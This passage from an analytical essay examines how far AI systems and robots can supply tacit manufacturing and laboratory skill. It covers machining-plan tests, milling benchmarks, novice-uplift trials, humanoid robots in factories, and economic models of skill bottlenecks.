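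Gemini's plans treated the rod as if it were stiff. When a lathe grips a rod at one end and the tool pushes on it sideways, the rod bends by an amount proportional to

L³ / d⁴

where L is the distance from the grip to the tool and d is the diameter. Machinists usually take special care once the length exceeds three diameters. At ten diameters the rod bends about 37 times as much as it would at three. It moves away from the tool, which then removes too little metal, and it can spring back and forth, which causes chatter. When Karvonen asked about chatter, Gemini suggested supporting the free end with a tailstock. This is a standard remedy for long work, but a tailstock presses along the rod and can make thin, soft brass bow.

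Karvonen learned a better method from mentors. The machinist starts with a bar 3/4 inch thick and cuts it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, working from the free end towards the grip. The metal between the tool and the grip stays four times as thick as the finished rod, so it bends 256 times less under the same push. A deep cut pushes harder than a light one, but not enough to cancel this advantage. The method goes against the usual written advice to take several light cuts, and Gemini did not propose it.

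Gemini also suggested an impossible way of holding the part. Its plan was to clamp one end of the rod in a block, machine the features at the other end, rotate the block a quarter turn, and drill a hole across the rod. But that hole belongs at the clamped end, inside the block, where the drill cannot reach it. Karvonen thought the plans read like the work of "someone who can parrot textbook knowledge but doesn't know what they're talking about".

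This small test used one machined part and one judge, who also wrote the reference answer. But the worst errors were objective, since no machinist could have carried out the clamping plan.

### Forty chances to go wrong

The mechanical engineer Andy ran a later, more systematic test in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, received drawings of two lathe parts and had to list every operation with its tool and positions. Software marked each list against 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks, most of which were essential. For instance, a machinist who trims the end of the bar and forgets to reset the position readout will get every later length wrong.

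The word "sometimes" in the title applies only to the easier part. No attempt at the harder one produced a complete working plan.

A model can know a lot about machining and still fail a test like this. If it passes each of 40 checks 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, only about 13 percent of its plans will be entirely correct. At 99 percent per check, the figure rises to 67 percent. In practice, one omission, such as leaving the free end unsupported, could make a plan fail several checks at once. Andy therefore expects scores to rise sharply once models apply a few skills consistently.

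The models usually put the operations in the right order. Andy included a deliberately unsuitable bar in the list, one big enough to contain the part but with only 5 mm left for holding it and cutting it off, and no model ever chose it. The models also withdrew the support before cutting the part free, so that it would not get trapped. These results seem better than Karvonen's, although picking a bar from a list is easier than devising a way to hold an awkward part.

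Many of the mistakes were lapses, in which a model left out an operation it had used correctly elsewhere. Asking the models to review their plans did not raise their scores, even when Andy added 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found a similar weakness in biology. It gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents, which used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the knowledge they needed.

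Andy's hints may have failed because they were a general list, and the models still had to work out which ones applied. A hint about the one thing that matters is much more useful, but the person writing it has already made the judgement that the model missed. However, *LabBench* rewards agreement with the laboratory's actual decisions, which may not always have been the only good choices.

### Letting software do the geometry

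By November 2026 AI systems could write complete milling programs for many parts. *MillBill* compares several systems on 100 designs from a public library. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote their own code to work out where the cutter should go. The MillBill agent used conventional geometric software for this, and a fairly small language model chose only the operations, tools and settings. A simulator ran each program and measured how much of the finished surface lay within 0.1 mm of the design.

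| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| Agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Agent built on GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 percent | 1.5 percent |
| MillBill's geometric software alone | 97.0 percent | 0.8 percent |
| The same software with a small language model | 97.4 percent | 0.5 percent |

GPT-6 Astra did well given that its agent had a budget of two dollars per part and no feedback from the simulator, while MillBill could revise its programs after seeing the errors. MillBill's first attempts averaged 95.6 percent, so revision accounts for more than half of its lead. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, the GPT-6 Astra agent scored slightly higher than MillBill, at 90.2 percent to 89.3 percent.

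The language model added only 0.4 percentage points to what the geometric software achieved alone. The software relies on standard practice that is already codified. This fits Willy Shih's argument that toolmakers have built most process knowledge into their machines, at least for planning a cutter's path. When the same small model had to write its own geometry code, it left only 7.9 percent of the surface within tolerance, a worse score than leaving the metal uncut.

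A score of 97.4 percent is the average share of surface area that was correct, not the share of parts that were good. A part with 3 percent of its surface wrong may be scrap if that 3 percent is the inside of a bearing hole.

The simulation also leaves out most of what made Karvonen's brass rod difficult. It does not model bending, vibration or wear. It does not check whether anyone could clamp the part or whether the tool holder would hit the clamp, so a program could get a perfect score for a part that no machinist could hold in place. It does not simulate thread cutting either, so it could not confirm the one feature that distinguishes the threaded shaft from a plain cylinder.

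Since April 2025, AI systems have therefore improved most clearly at reading shapes and computing paths. These tests give much less evidence about whether the systems have learned how metal behaves when a tool pushes on it.

### Novices with an AI adviser

An AI system can do without a machinist's feel for a cut if it can advise the person at the machine. The largest trial of such advice took place in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. In four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted standard procedures such as measuring small amounts of liquid and keeping cells alive. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.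 Nobody taught either group the procedures, and participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The trial was designed to test whether AI makes dangerous biology easier for beginners, but it is also unusually good evidence on whether AI can guide unskilled people through practical work. Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the other group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. That is too few to estimate the size of any effect with much precision, and the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

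Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected higher success rates, predicting that 27 percent of participants would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it. In an article published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's organisers points out that a leading model had recently outperformed 94 percent of specialists on written troubleshooting questions in their own fields. Answering an expert's question is evidently easier for a model than helping a beginner who does not know what to ask.

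AI did help people make progress. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. Chance could just about explain the difference in success rates. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

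Of the participants without AI, 55 percent succeeded in growing cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder. The work requires careful handling and judging by sight whether the cells are healthy, which newcomers traditionally learn from a mentor. Some practical skills may need less personal teaching than experts suppose, at least when learners have eight weeks, unlimited attempts and a fully equipped laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how to handle the materials.

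Participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, those who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, people first had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Because 12 of the 56 completed the task, the original count made the bench work look like the main obstacle.

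The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 out of 29) instead of 21 percent. This is probably an upper estimate for the whole group, since people who chose well may also have been better at the manual work. But it means that much of the failure came from errors in the AI systems' knowledge of biology, which developers can correct without teaching anyone a manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and answer poorly worded questions better. A new trial would probably show a larger benefit, although their analysis did not test any new novices in a laboratory.

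### An adviser that can watch

The models in the biology trial received only the text and photographs that people gave them. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that monitors work through goggles, much like the AI-directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar describe, in a cleanroom where people make microscopic devices. The system first recorded experienced users following a written procedure and matched the recordings to the procedure's steps. When a novice wore the goggles, the system identified their current step, told them what to do next and pointed out mistakes.

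One procedure was to etch a surface in a vacuum chamber. Novices who had only the machine's manual hesitated, did things in the wrong order and often failed to finish. Those with the goggles were as productive as a typical experienced user. Another procedure was to spread a thin film of liquid over a disc by spinning it. Novices with the goggles got the thickness within the target range on their first attempt. Those with the manual either failed to make a continuous film or got the thickness badly wrong.

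The experiments do not establish Lin and colleagues' claim that their system can reduce the time needed to acquire such skills from months or years to hours. The machines did the delicate work in both procedures, so a novice who followed the right steps with the right settings needed little dexterity. A manual is also a weak baseline, and a video or an experienced colleague would have been a harder test.

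The Korean news article *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (OhmyNews, 2026) reports that complete beginners using AI glasses called LabOS produced data within a week that was indistinguishable from that of a researcher with ten years' experience. But the only judge of the data the article mentions is a professor who helped develop the system.

The cleanroom novices probably did better than those in the biology trial partly because experts had already worked out the procedure and provided a good example of each step. The biology novices had to find a procedure and decide which materials it needed. A factory that already makes a product could give its recruits the kind of help the cleanroom novices had, but the first people to build a new AI-designed machine would have to work more like the biology novices.

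Factories have tried to guide workers through headsets for some time. According to the survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), earlier glasses helped workers learn assembly procedures, but companies struggled to write the instructions, track the parts, make the display readable and fit the glasses into normal production. *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale* (Alagusundaram, 2026) argues that wider use depends less on the headsets than on recognising equipment and connecting to its live data. AI could remove some of these obstacles, since the cleanroom system drew much of its guidance from recordings of experts.

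Another survey, *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), recommends that researchers retest people later, on a new example and without the glasses. Lin and colleagues' results show what novices could do with help, so they are good evidence that AI can let more workers use what a few experts know, but weak evidence that it can turn those workers into experts.

### Learning from what experts do

An AI system can also learn a skill from records of skilled people at work. In the study of 5,179 customer-support agents mentioned earlier, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant spread the habits of the best agents to their colleagues. Their data come from 2020 and 2021, so the assistant was primitive by present standards, but it had the advantage of learning from written conversations, which contain nearly all of a support agent's work.

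In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more directly with mathematics tutors. They gave the language model GPT-4o a set of 320 short conversations in which a child makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked the model to describe how the experts think, then compared its description with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had produced by interviewing four expert tutors.

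They then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to children's mistakes. Some received one of the guides and others none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were.

| Guidance the novices received | Average shortfall from expert replies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 points |
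| The guide based on interviews with experts | 0.43 points |
| GPT-4o's guide, written after reading the conversations | None (0.09 points ahead) |

The model's general knowledge therefore helped about as much as what the experts could say about themselves. The model did better only after it was shown what the experts did, and it lost that advantage when it had to express the lesson in three steps, like the interview guide.

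The improvement came mainly from tone. The model's guide told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort first and to finish with encouragement. The interview guide included encouragement only as one of ten possible strategies. The difference in usefulness between the two guides was small enough to be due to chance, and Cho and colleagues did not test whether any child learned more. The study is good evidence that AI can notice a habit that experts fail to emphasise, though this habit would not have been hard to describe.

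Machine shops may have similar records. Andy suspects their old hard drives contain valuable training data, in which drawings and inspection results could be paired with the programs that cut the parts. A model trained on enough of these might learn that experienced shops cut slender brass rods from thick bar in one deep pass, even if none of the machinists had explained why. But the programs don't record the sounds that led machinists to stop the machine.

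### Which kinds of tacit knowledge AI supplies

AI systems already supply a good deal of relational tacit knowledge, which Collins defines as knowledge that someone could explain but has not. The cleanroom goggles showed novices which step came next and when they had made a mistake. GPT-4o turned the tutors' unstated habits into advice. The main exceptions are facts that nobody has recorded, such as the misalignment of a particular lathe's centres. AI systems, like human experts, may also fail to mention what they know. The agents in *LabBench* brought up what they knew only after someone prompted them.

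There is much less evidence that AI can give people somatic tacit knowledge, or bodily skill. The cleanroom novices hardly needed it, and many of the biology novices acquired it by practising, with or without AI. An adviser can shorten that practice by explaining what went wrong, and AI may have done this for the people who learned to grow cells six days sooner. None of these experiments involved a skill like welding, in which the worker must correct a movement while making it. An AI system that controls a robot might have such a skill but be unable to teach it to a person.

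The results for collective tacit knowledge are more encouraging than Collins's account would suggest. Whether a tutor's tone is right depends partly on what teachers and children expect, and GPT-4o picked up enough of those expectations from a few hundred examples. It could do this because an existing community had left a record of them. An AI system could probably learn in the same way which scratches an inspector accepts on a familiar shaft, although someone would have to tell it when a customer became stricter. There are no past decisions to learn from when nobody has built a machine before, so people or AI systems will have to find out which flaws matter by seeing which of the first machines fail.

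## How much skilled manual work robots can do

Some robots now learn bodily skills from examples, as Cheng thought a neural network could. Most factory robots still repeat movements that an engineer programmed. This is reliable only if every part arrives in the same place and keeps its shape.

### Imitation, practice and simulation

The most common way to teach a robot a skill is imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. A neural network then learns to predict the next few movements from the camera images. The most general networks of this kind, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), also take written instructions as input. Developers train them on many tasks and several kinds of robot before teaching them a particular job.

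The data are expensive. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They point out that a robot that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, and that its small errors build up. They therefore add practice:

1. The robot attempts the task repeatedly. A person records whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
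2. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. The estimate gets worse if, say, the robot drops the shirt it is folding.
3. The software compares what followed each movement with the estimate, and labels the movement as better or worse than expected.
4. The robot's main network trains on all the movements with their labels. When the robot goes to work, the software asks the network for the better kind.

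On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the robots' output per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The developer reported these results itself, but they suggest that a robot can improve on its human operator's demonstrations. People still had to demonstrate each task and judge the attempts.

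Simulation is cheaper, because a computer can run many virtual robots at once and nothing breaks when they fall over. It is less useful for conditions that nobody knows how to model. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes humanoid robots from Leju Robotics at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Oil stains, moving people and changing light made the work harder than it had been in the laboratory. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before their hands could hold the parts steadily. This supports Reed's view that AI systems will have to learn some jobs in working factories.

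Robots also struggle to use a skill in a new place. The humanoid maker Figure claims that its robots completed 56 percent of trials of household tasks, such as making beds, in 30 homes they had never been in. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives a success rate of 9 percent for a version that had not trained on Figure's data about human behaviour. More data evidently helped a lot, but a robot that fails almost half the time is still far less able than a tradesman to work in an unfamiliar house.

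### Packing a bag and soldering a cable

Two trials on production lines show what it takes to teach a robot one manual job. In the first, engineers at Siemens spent about two weeks in a German factory teaching a pair of robot arms to pack an accessory bag. The robot had to pick a transparent bag from a pile, put it into the space beside a product in a cardboard box, and leave nothing sticking up that would stop the box from closing. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team used a general vision-language-action (VLA) model and 2,535 demonstrations, totalling about ten hours.

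People doing this job shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the space. The robot could do neither, because an operator could not shake the bag consistently by remote control or curl it with the dexterity the robot allowed. The VLA also had no memory to keep track of repeated movements such as shaking. Instead, the engineers had the robot lift the bag and let gravity settle the contents. Imitation can therefore lose part of a skill before training starts, because the demonstrations include only what a person can do with the robot's hands.

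The results "did not meet expectations". In 65 percent of the failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. In 23 percent, the robot picked up several bags at once because it could not see where one transparent bag ended and the next began. Zhu and colleagues do not give an overall success rate, but their percentages would fit 13 failures in each of two trials of about 30 bags. If that is right, the robot packed a little under 60 percent of the bags correctly.

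The second trial went much better. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot push three flexible cables into holes in an electric motor and solder them. The gap around each cable was only 0.3 to 0.6 mm. Machines already did the rest of the work on the line, but a skilled worker had done this step by hand.

The robot made 108 motors in five hours and ten minutes, and 322 of its 324 cable operations succeeded. It averaged 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Including the time it paused because people came near, it finished a motor every 172 seconds. Korean workers stop for ten minutes in each hour, which brings their average to about 169 seconds, so the robot nearly matched them over a shift.

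The recordings for the whole job lasted about 41 minutes. That was enough because engineers had broken the job into small steps, used learning only for the steps that varied, and programmed the rest conventionally. Kim and colleagues also gave the same recordings to the VLA that Siemens had used, and it inserted cables less reliably than conventional programming did. But their own approach took a year to develop. A year per job would be far too slow for a factory that kept receiving new designs, though an experienced team could probably do a second, similar job faster.

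The engineers solved the problem of touch with a simple sensor. The cameras could not show whether a cable had caught on the edge of a hole, so the engineers put a force gauge under the motor. When the force rose too high, the robot pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again. Collins expected that engineers could build bodily skill into machines in roughly this way, but someone still had to know that the cables catch and where to put the gauge.

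Five hours is also too short to reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 operations has about a 72 percent chance of not appearing in a run of 324. Robots that learn from recordings have the same difficulty, because the recordings contain few or no examples of unusual faults. Kim and colleagues work for the robot's maker, but they report the failures and tested the motors with the factory's usual checks, so their results deserve more weight than most company claims about humanoids.

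### Humanoids on the production line

A humanoid robot could in principle move from one job to another without a purpose-built workstation. The table gives results from four makers, taken from Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, City News Service, Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), and Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The makers or their customers appear to have supplied all the numbers.

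| Robot and job | Amount of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, placing sheet metal for welding at BMW | Over 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts | A target of over 99 percent correct, with no actual rate given |
| Leju's Kuavo, loading machines at ZhaoFeng | About 1,000 hours and 60,000 parts | Over 98 percent success, in 35 to 40 seconds against 15 for a skilled worker |
| Xiaomi's humanoid, supplying nuts to a car assembly station | Three hours in March 2026, not given for July | 90.2 percent success in March and 98 percent in July, against about 99 percent for people |
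| UBTech's Walker S2, moving parts and stacking boxes | Not given | 30 to 50 percent of a worker's productivity |

Figure's robot loaded fewer parts than its 1,250 hours of running time would allow at the pace BMW required. It loaded three parts per cycle, and BMW required a cycle of 84 seconds, so the 90,000 parts it loaded would have taken 700 hours at that pace. The robot may have been slower than required, or it may have spent much of the time in tests or waiting for the line. Figure also had a goal of no human interventions per shift but doesn't report how many there were.

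Interventions matter because a robot that often needs human help saves little labour. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a better kind of test, in which a humanoid works for an hour without a break while the operator logs every reset. Chip.pl notes that Xiaomi doesn't disclose interventions either, and that a success rate of 98 percent means twice as many failures as 99 percent, or about eight in an eight-hour shift instead of four.

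BMW was satisfied enough with its humanoid robots to continue using them. According to TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026), the newer Figure 03, which has touch sensors in its hands, is due to sort parts onto trolleys at the same plant. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW manager saying in August 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans". Slow robots may still be worth using if they are cheap, because they can work at night. UBTech's robot also needs a person to change its hands between some tasks.

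None of these jobs would take an apprentice years to learn. City News Service says humanoids are not expected to do wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car plants for at least another eight years. Other robots already do some of this work, including the arms that weld the sheet metal Figure 02 loaded. Xiaomi's failure rate fell from almost 10 percent to 2 percent in four months, so an eight-year forecast deserves little confidence. But that improvement was in handing over nuts, which is weak evidence of how quickly a humanoid could learn to weld the back of a pipe.

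### Language models at the controls

Much of the skilled work in using a robot is done on a computer. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment with eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and asked each team to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

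Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method, and needed a hint from the organisers. There were only two teams, so the difference could partly reflect who was on each. That team was also at an unusual disadvantage because its members were used to working with Claude every day.

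In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team. The model used in 2025 could not even connect to the robot on its own.

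Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough to bring it back. After some practice with a hand controller, people could bring the ball back by watching where it rolled and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched it, so the robot was capable of the task. Fetching the ball needed something closer to bodily skill than the four completed tasks, which depended mostly on codified knowledge about sensors and software.

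Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve language models on several robots, mostly in simulation. The results depended heavily on how much of the movement a model had to control:

- When models chose every movement of a robot arm's hand in a simulated kitchen, the best completed 5.5 percent of the tasks and many completed none.
- No model could get a collapsed humanoid to stand up, whether it commanded the joints itself or wrote a program to do so.
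- Models did far better at kitchen tasks when a VLA proposed each movement and they could accept or change it. But every model did worse than the VLA did alone, because it sometimes overruled good proposals.
- On three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all, the strongest models sometimes succeeded by correcting it.

Speed is one obstacle. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models generated each command. Models also lose track of where objects are. Adding a pointer that reported what was at a chosen spot and how far away it was raised the best model's success on ten kitchen tasks from 6 to 32 percent. On a real robot dog, one model wrongly identified a rubbish bin straight ahead as being safely to one side, and the robot dragged the bin along for a couple of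 metres.

These models are older than the ones that wrote milling programs in the *MillBill* tests, and newer ones would probably do better. The results support Binder's argument that hardware is good enough, since the same arm did much more with a specialised controller. They also suggest that a language model can know about a trade without being able to control the movements it requires. For now, a capable robot will probably need a language model to plan the work and a separate network, trained on demonstrations and practice, to carry it out.

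### Designing the skill out

Most factories that use robots have made the work predictable enough that the robots need little skill. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, and factories installed over 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Companies sold only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use, many of them to research institutions or to firms collecting training data, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

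Simpler machines often do the same job better than humanoids. A fixed arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, less than a third of the time Leju's humanoid takes. Carscoops quotes Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as saying that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". But someone has to adapt a fixed arm whenever the product changes, which happens often in small factories.

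Changing the product can help more than improving the robot. Most of the failures at Siemens happened because something was left on top of the product and the box had to close flat. A slightly deeper box might have made many of those attempts acceptable, but it would have used more cardboard and shipping space. An AI system that designs a product could evaluate such changes from the beginning if it had information on which movements are difficult for robots.

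Metal printing goes further, because one machine can make many shapes without tools specific to each. In June 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 test-fired a small rocket engine whose design its software had generated. A German firm printed the engine from copper alloy powder, melting it layer by layer with a laser. Machinists therefore did not have to cut the narrow cooling channels inside the engine's wall, which are slow and difficult to make by older methods.

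Several skilled steps remained. Copper reflects laser light and conducts heat away quickly, so someone had to find printer settings that would melt it properly. People normally have to clear loose powder from a printed metal part's channels, heat-treat the part, cut it off the plate it was printed on, and machine the threads and sealing surfaces, which are too rough as printed. Specialists then have to connect the engine to a test stand and fire it safely. The design avoided much of the usual machining, but it relied on firms that already knew how to print, finish and test such parts. One engine is also little evidence of whether a factory could make hundreds that all worked.

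### Who looks after the machines

A common objection is that automation only moves the need for skill from production to set-up and maintenance. Automation World argues that the hardest person to find is the one who keeps an automated line running and improves it. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend*, reporting on the robot federation's latest figures, says automation is increasing demand for specialists in almost all industries.

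How much labour robots save depends on how many of them one person can look after. Suppose a robot works at the pace of Xiaomi's, about 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift, and a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure. At 90 percent success, the robot would take up more than three hours of that person's shift, so one person could look after two robots, or three with difficulty. At 98 percent, one person could look after twelve. Most of the labour saving therefore comes from the last few percentage points of reliability.

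Clearing a jam takes less skill than repairing the robot. The forearm was the part of Figure 02 that failed most often at BMW, because it packed motors, wiring and electronics into a small, hot space. In response, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the next model's wrist. A maker can eliminate some maintenance by redesigning the robot, but only after it has seen which parts fail.

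The soldering trial suggests how a robot could change an operator's work. One operator had been running a dipping machine, soldering the cables and inspecting the motors in turn, which took 319 seconds per motor. With the robot soldering, all three jobs could go on at once, which Kim and colleagues estimate would cut the time to between 160 and 176 seconds. The operator would load parts every 12 to 15 minutes, inspect the motors and deal with faults. Correcting each of the trial's two bad cables by hand took about 47 seconds. Someone who used to solder all day can do this easily, but a later operator might never have learned how to solder.

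The objection is therefore partly right. Robots can reduce the number of people a factory needs while making it more dependent on a few workers who take longer to train. This is usually worthwhile in ordinary production, since one technician can support many machines. It helps less when a factory is starting up, because engineers have to finish setting up the robots before the robots can save any labour.

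AI may also make set-up and maintenance easier. BMW Group says its assistant Factory Genius searches equipment data and past reports and suggests a repair within seconds (*How AI helps Maintain Manufacturing Equipment*, 2025). In Project Fetch, the time needed to connect a computer to unfamiliar hardware fell from hours to minutes. Such help should be greatest for software faults, since someone still has to replace a worn bearing, and for machines that have been running for years, since a new machine has no past reports to search.

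Automation World expects automation to spread slowly among small firms that make many different products in small batches. Prototype shops like the ones where Karvonen worked are an extreme case, since they may make a part only once. A robot that needs a year of engineering, or even two weeks of demonstrations, is of little use for making a single part, such as one for the prototype of an AI-designed machine.

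## How much a scarce skill slows the whole economy

Suppose robots and AI systems take over most factory work, but people still have to build the first examples of each new machine and get each new production line running. These tasks might employ only one worker in twenty. Whether they would slow the rest of the economy depends on how well producers can manage with less of this work and how many other workers can learn to do it.

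### When one bad step spoils the product

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, treats production as a series of tasks that all have to go right. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. Leaving machinery aside, a product that takes n tasks is worth on average

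V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where V is its value if nobody makes a mistake. With twenty workers whose q is 0.99, the product keeps about 82 percent of its value. If a novice with a q of 0.5 replaces one of them, it keeps about 41 percent. Hiring a second novice does not help, because Kremer assumes that several less skilled workers cannot stand in for one good one.

That is too strict for some trades. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Cotton mills seem to have had many such jobs. Kremer cites a study of early twentieth-century mills in which a New England worker did as much as 1.5 British workers or nearly six Japanese workers on the same equipment, which implies that one British worker did as much as about four Japanese workers. Yet Juhász and colleagues found that by 1910 Japan's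 modern mills produced nearly as much per unit of capital as Britain's. Japanese owners had apparently made up the difference by employing more people. Employing more people would not make up for a lack of skill on a weld that has to pass an X-ray.

A shop could still let a novice try the weld several times and keep the best attempt, if pipe is cheap and the inspector catches the flaws. Kremer finds that when tasks follow one another, the most reliable workers should do the last ones, because a late mistake destroys more finished work. In Rembrandt's studio, assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, while he painted the face and hands. For a new machine, the late stages are assembly, start-up and testing. If robots made parts almost free, mistakes in these stages would cost less, and it would be easier to use people who are still learning. Cheap parts would help much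 less when a mistake wrecks the only test stand or stays hidden until the machine is in use.

### Unlimited designs, limited hands

Kremer's model deals with the quality of work, but a shortage of skilled people also limits how much work gets done. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol's idea of cost disease. As some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper and make up less of the economy, so the industries that have not improved matter more.

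The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily producers replace one kind of work with another. When σ is one half, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of skilled work leads producers to use about half a percent less of it relative to other work. When σ is zero, they must use the two in fixed proportions, like nuts and bolts. When σ is above one, a large enough supply of one kind of work can make up for any shortage of another.

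Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks "weak links" when σ is below one. They calculate what happens if AI makes one group of tasks unlimited and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at the preferred value of 0.3. Office work accounts for a third of all costs, but an unlimited supply of it would raise output by only about 18 percent if σ is 0.3.

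Engineering design is also a small share of the cost of most products, so this formula implies that an unlimited supply of designs would add little. This is a fair estimate of the value of more designs, but not of better ones, because the formula treats a design as one more input, like an hour of cleaning. A good design can reduce the work needed to make every copy of the product.

The office-work calculation also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they were as numerous as the existing physical workers and could do that work equally well, the gain would be about 48 percent instead of 18, with the other assumptions unchanged, so retraining can matter more than the original automation.

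### One task in twenty

In a hypothetical economy, labour is spread evenly over 100 equally important tasks, and AI then becomes able to do unlimited amounts of 95 of them. If products need all the tasks in fixed proportions, output can grow only as fast as the amount of work done on the other five. Without new workers for those five, output does not rise. If everyone freed from the 95 automated tasks can do the remaining five as well as the existing workers, each of the five gets 20 times as many workers, and output rises 20-fold.

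Producers have more room when σ is one half. If the automated tasks expand by a factor of a and the skilled ones by a factor of m, output expands by a factor of Y, where

1/Y = 0.95/a + 0.05/m

As a becomes very large, the first term disappears and Y approaches 20 times m. Output can therefore rise up to 20-fold if the skilled workforce stays the same, and up to 400-fold if all the freed workers join it. The table also includes Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3.

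| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if no freed worker can do the remaining tasks | Ceiling if every freed worker can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No increase | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

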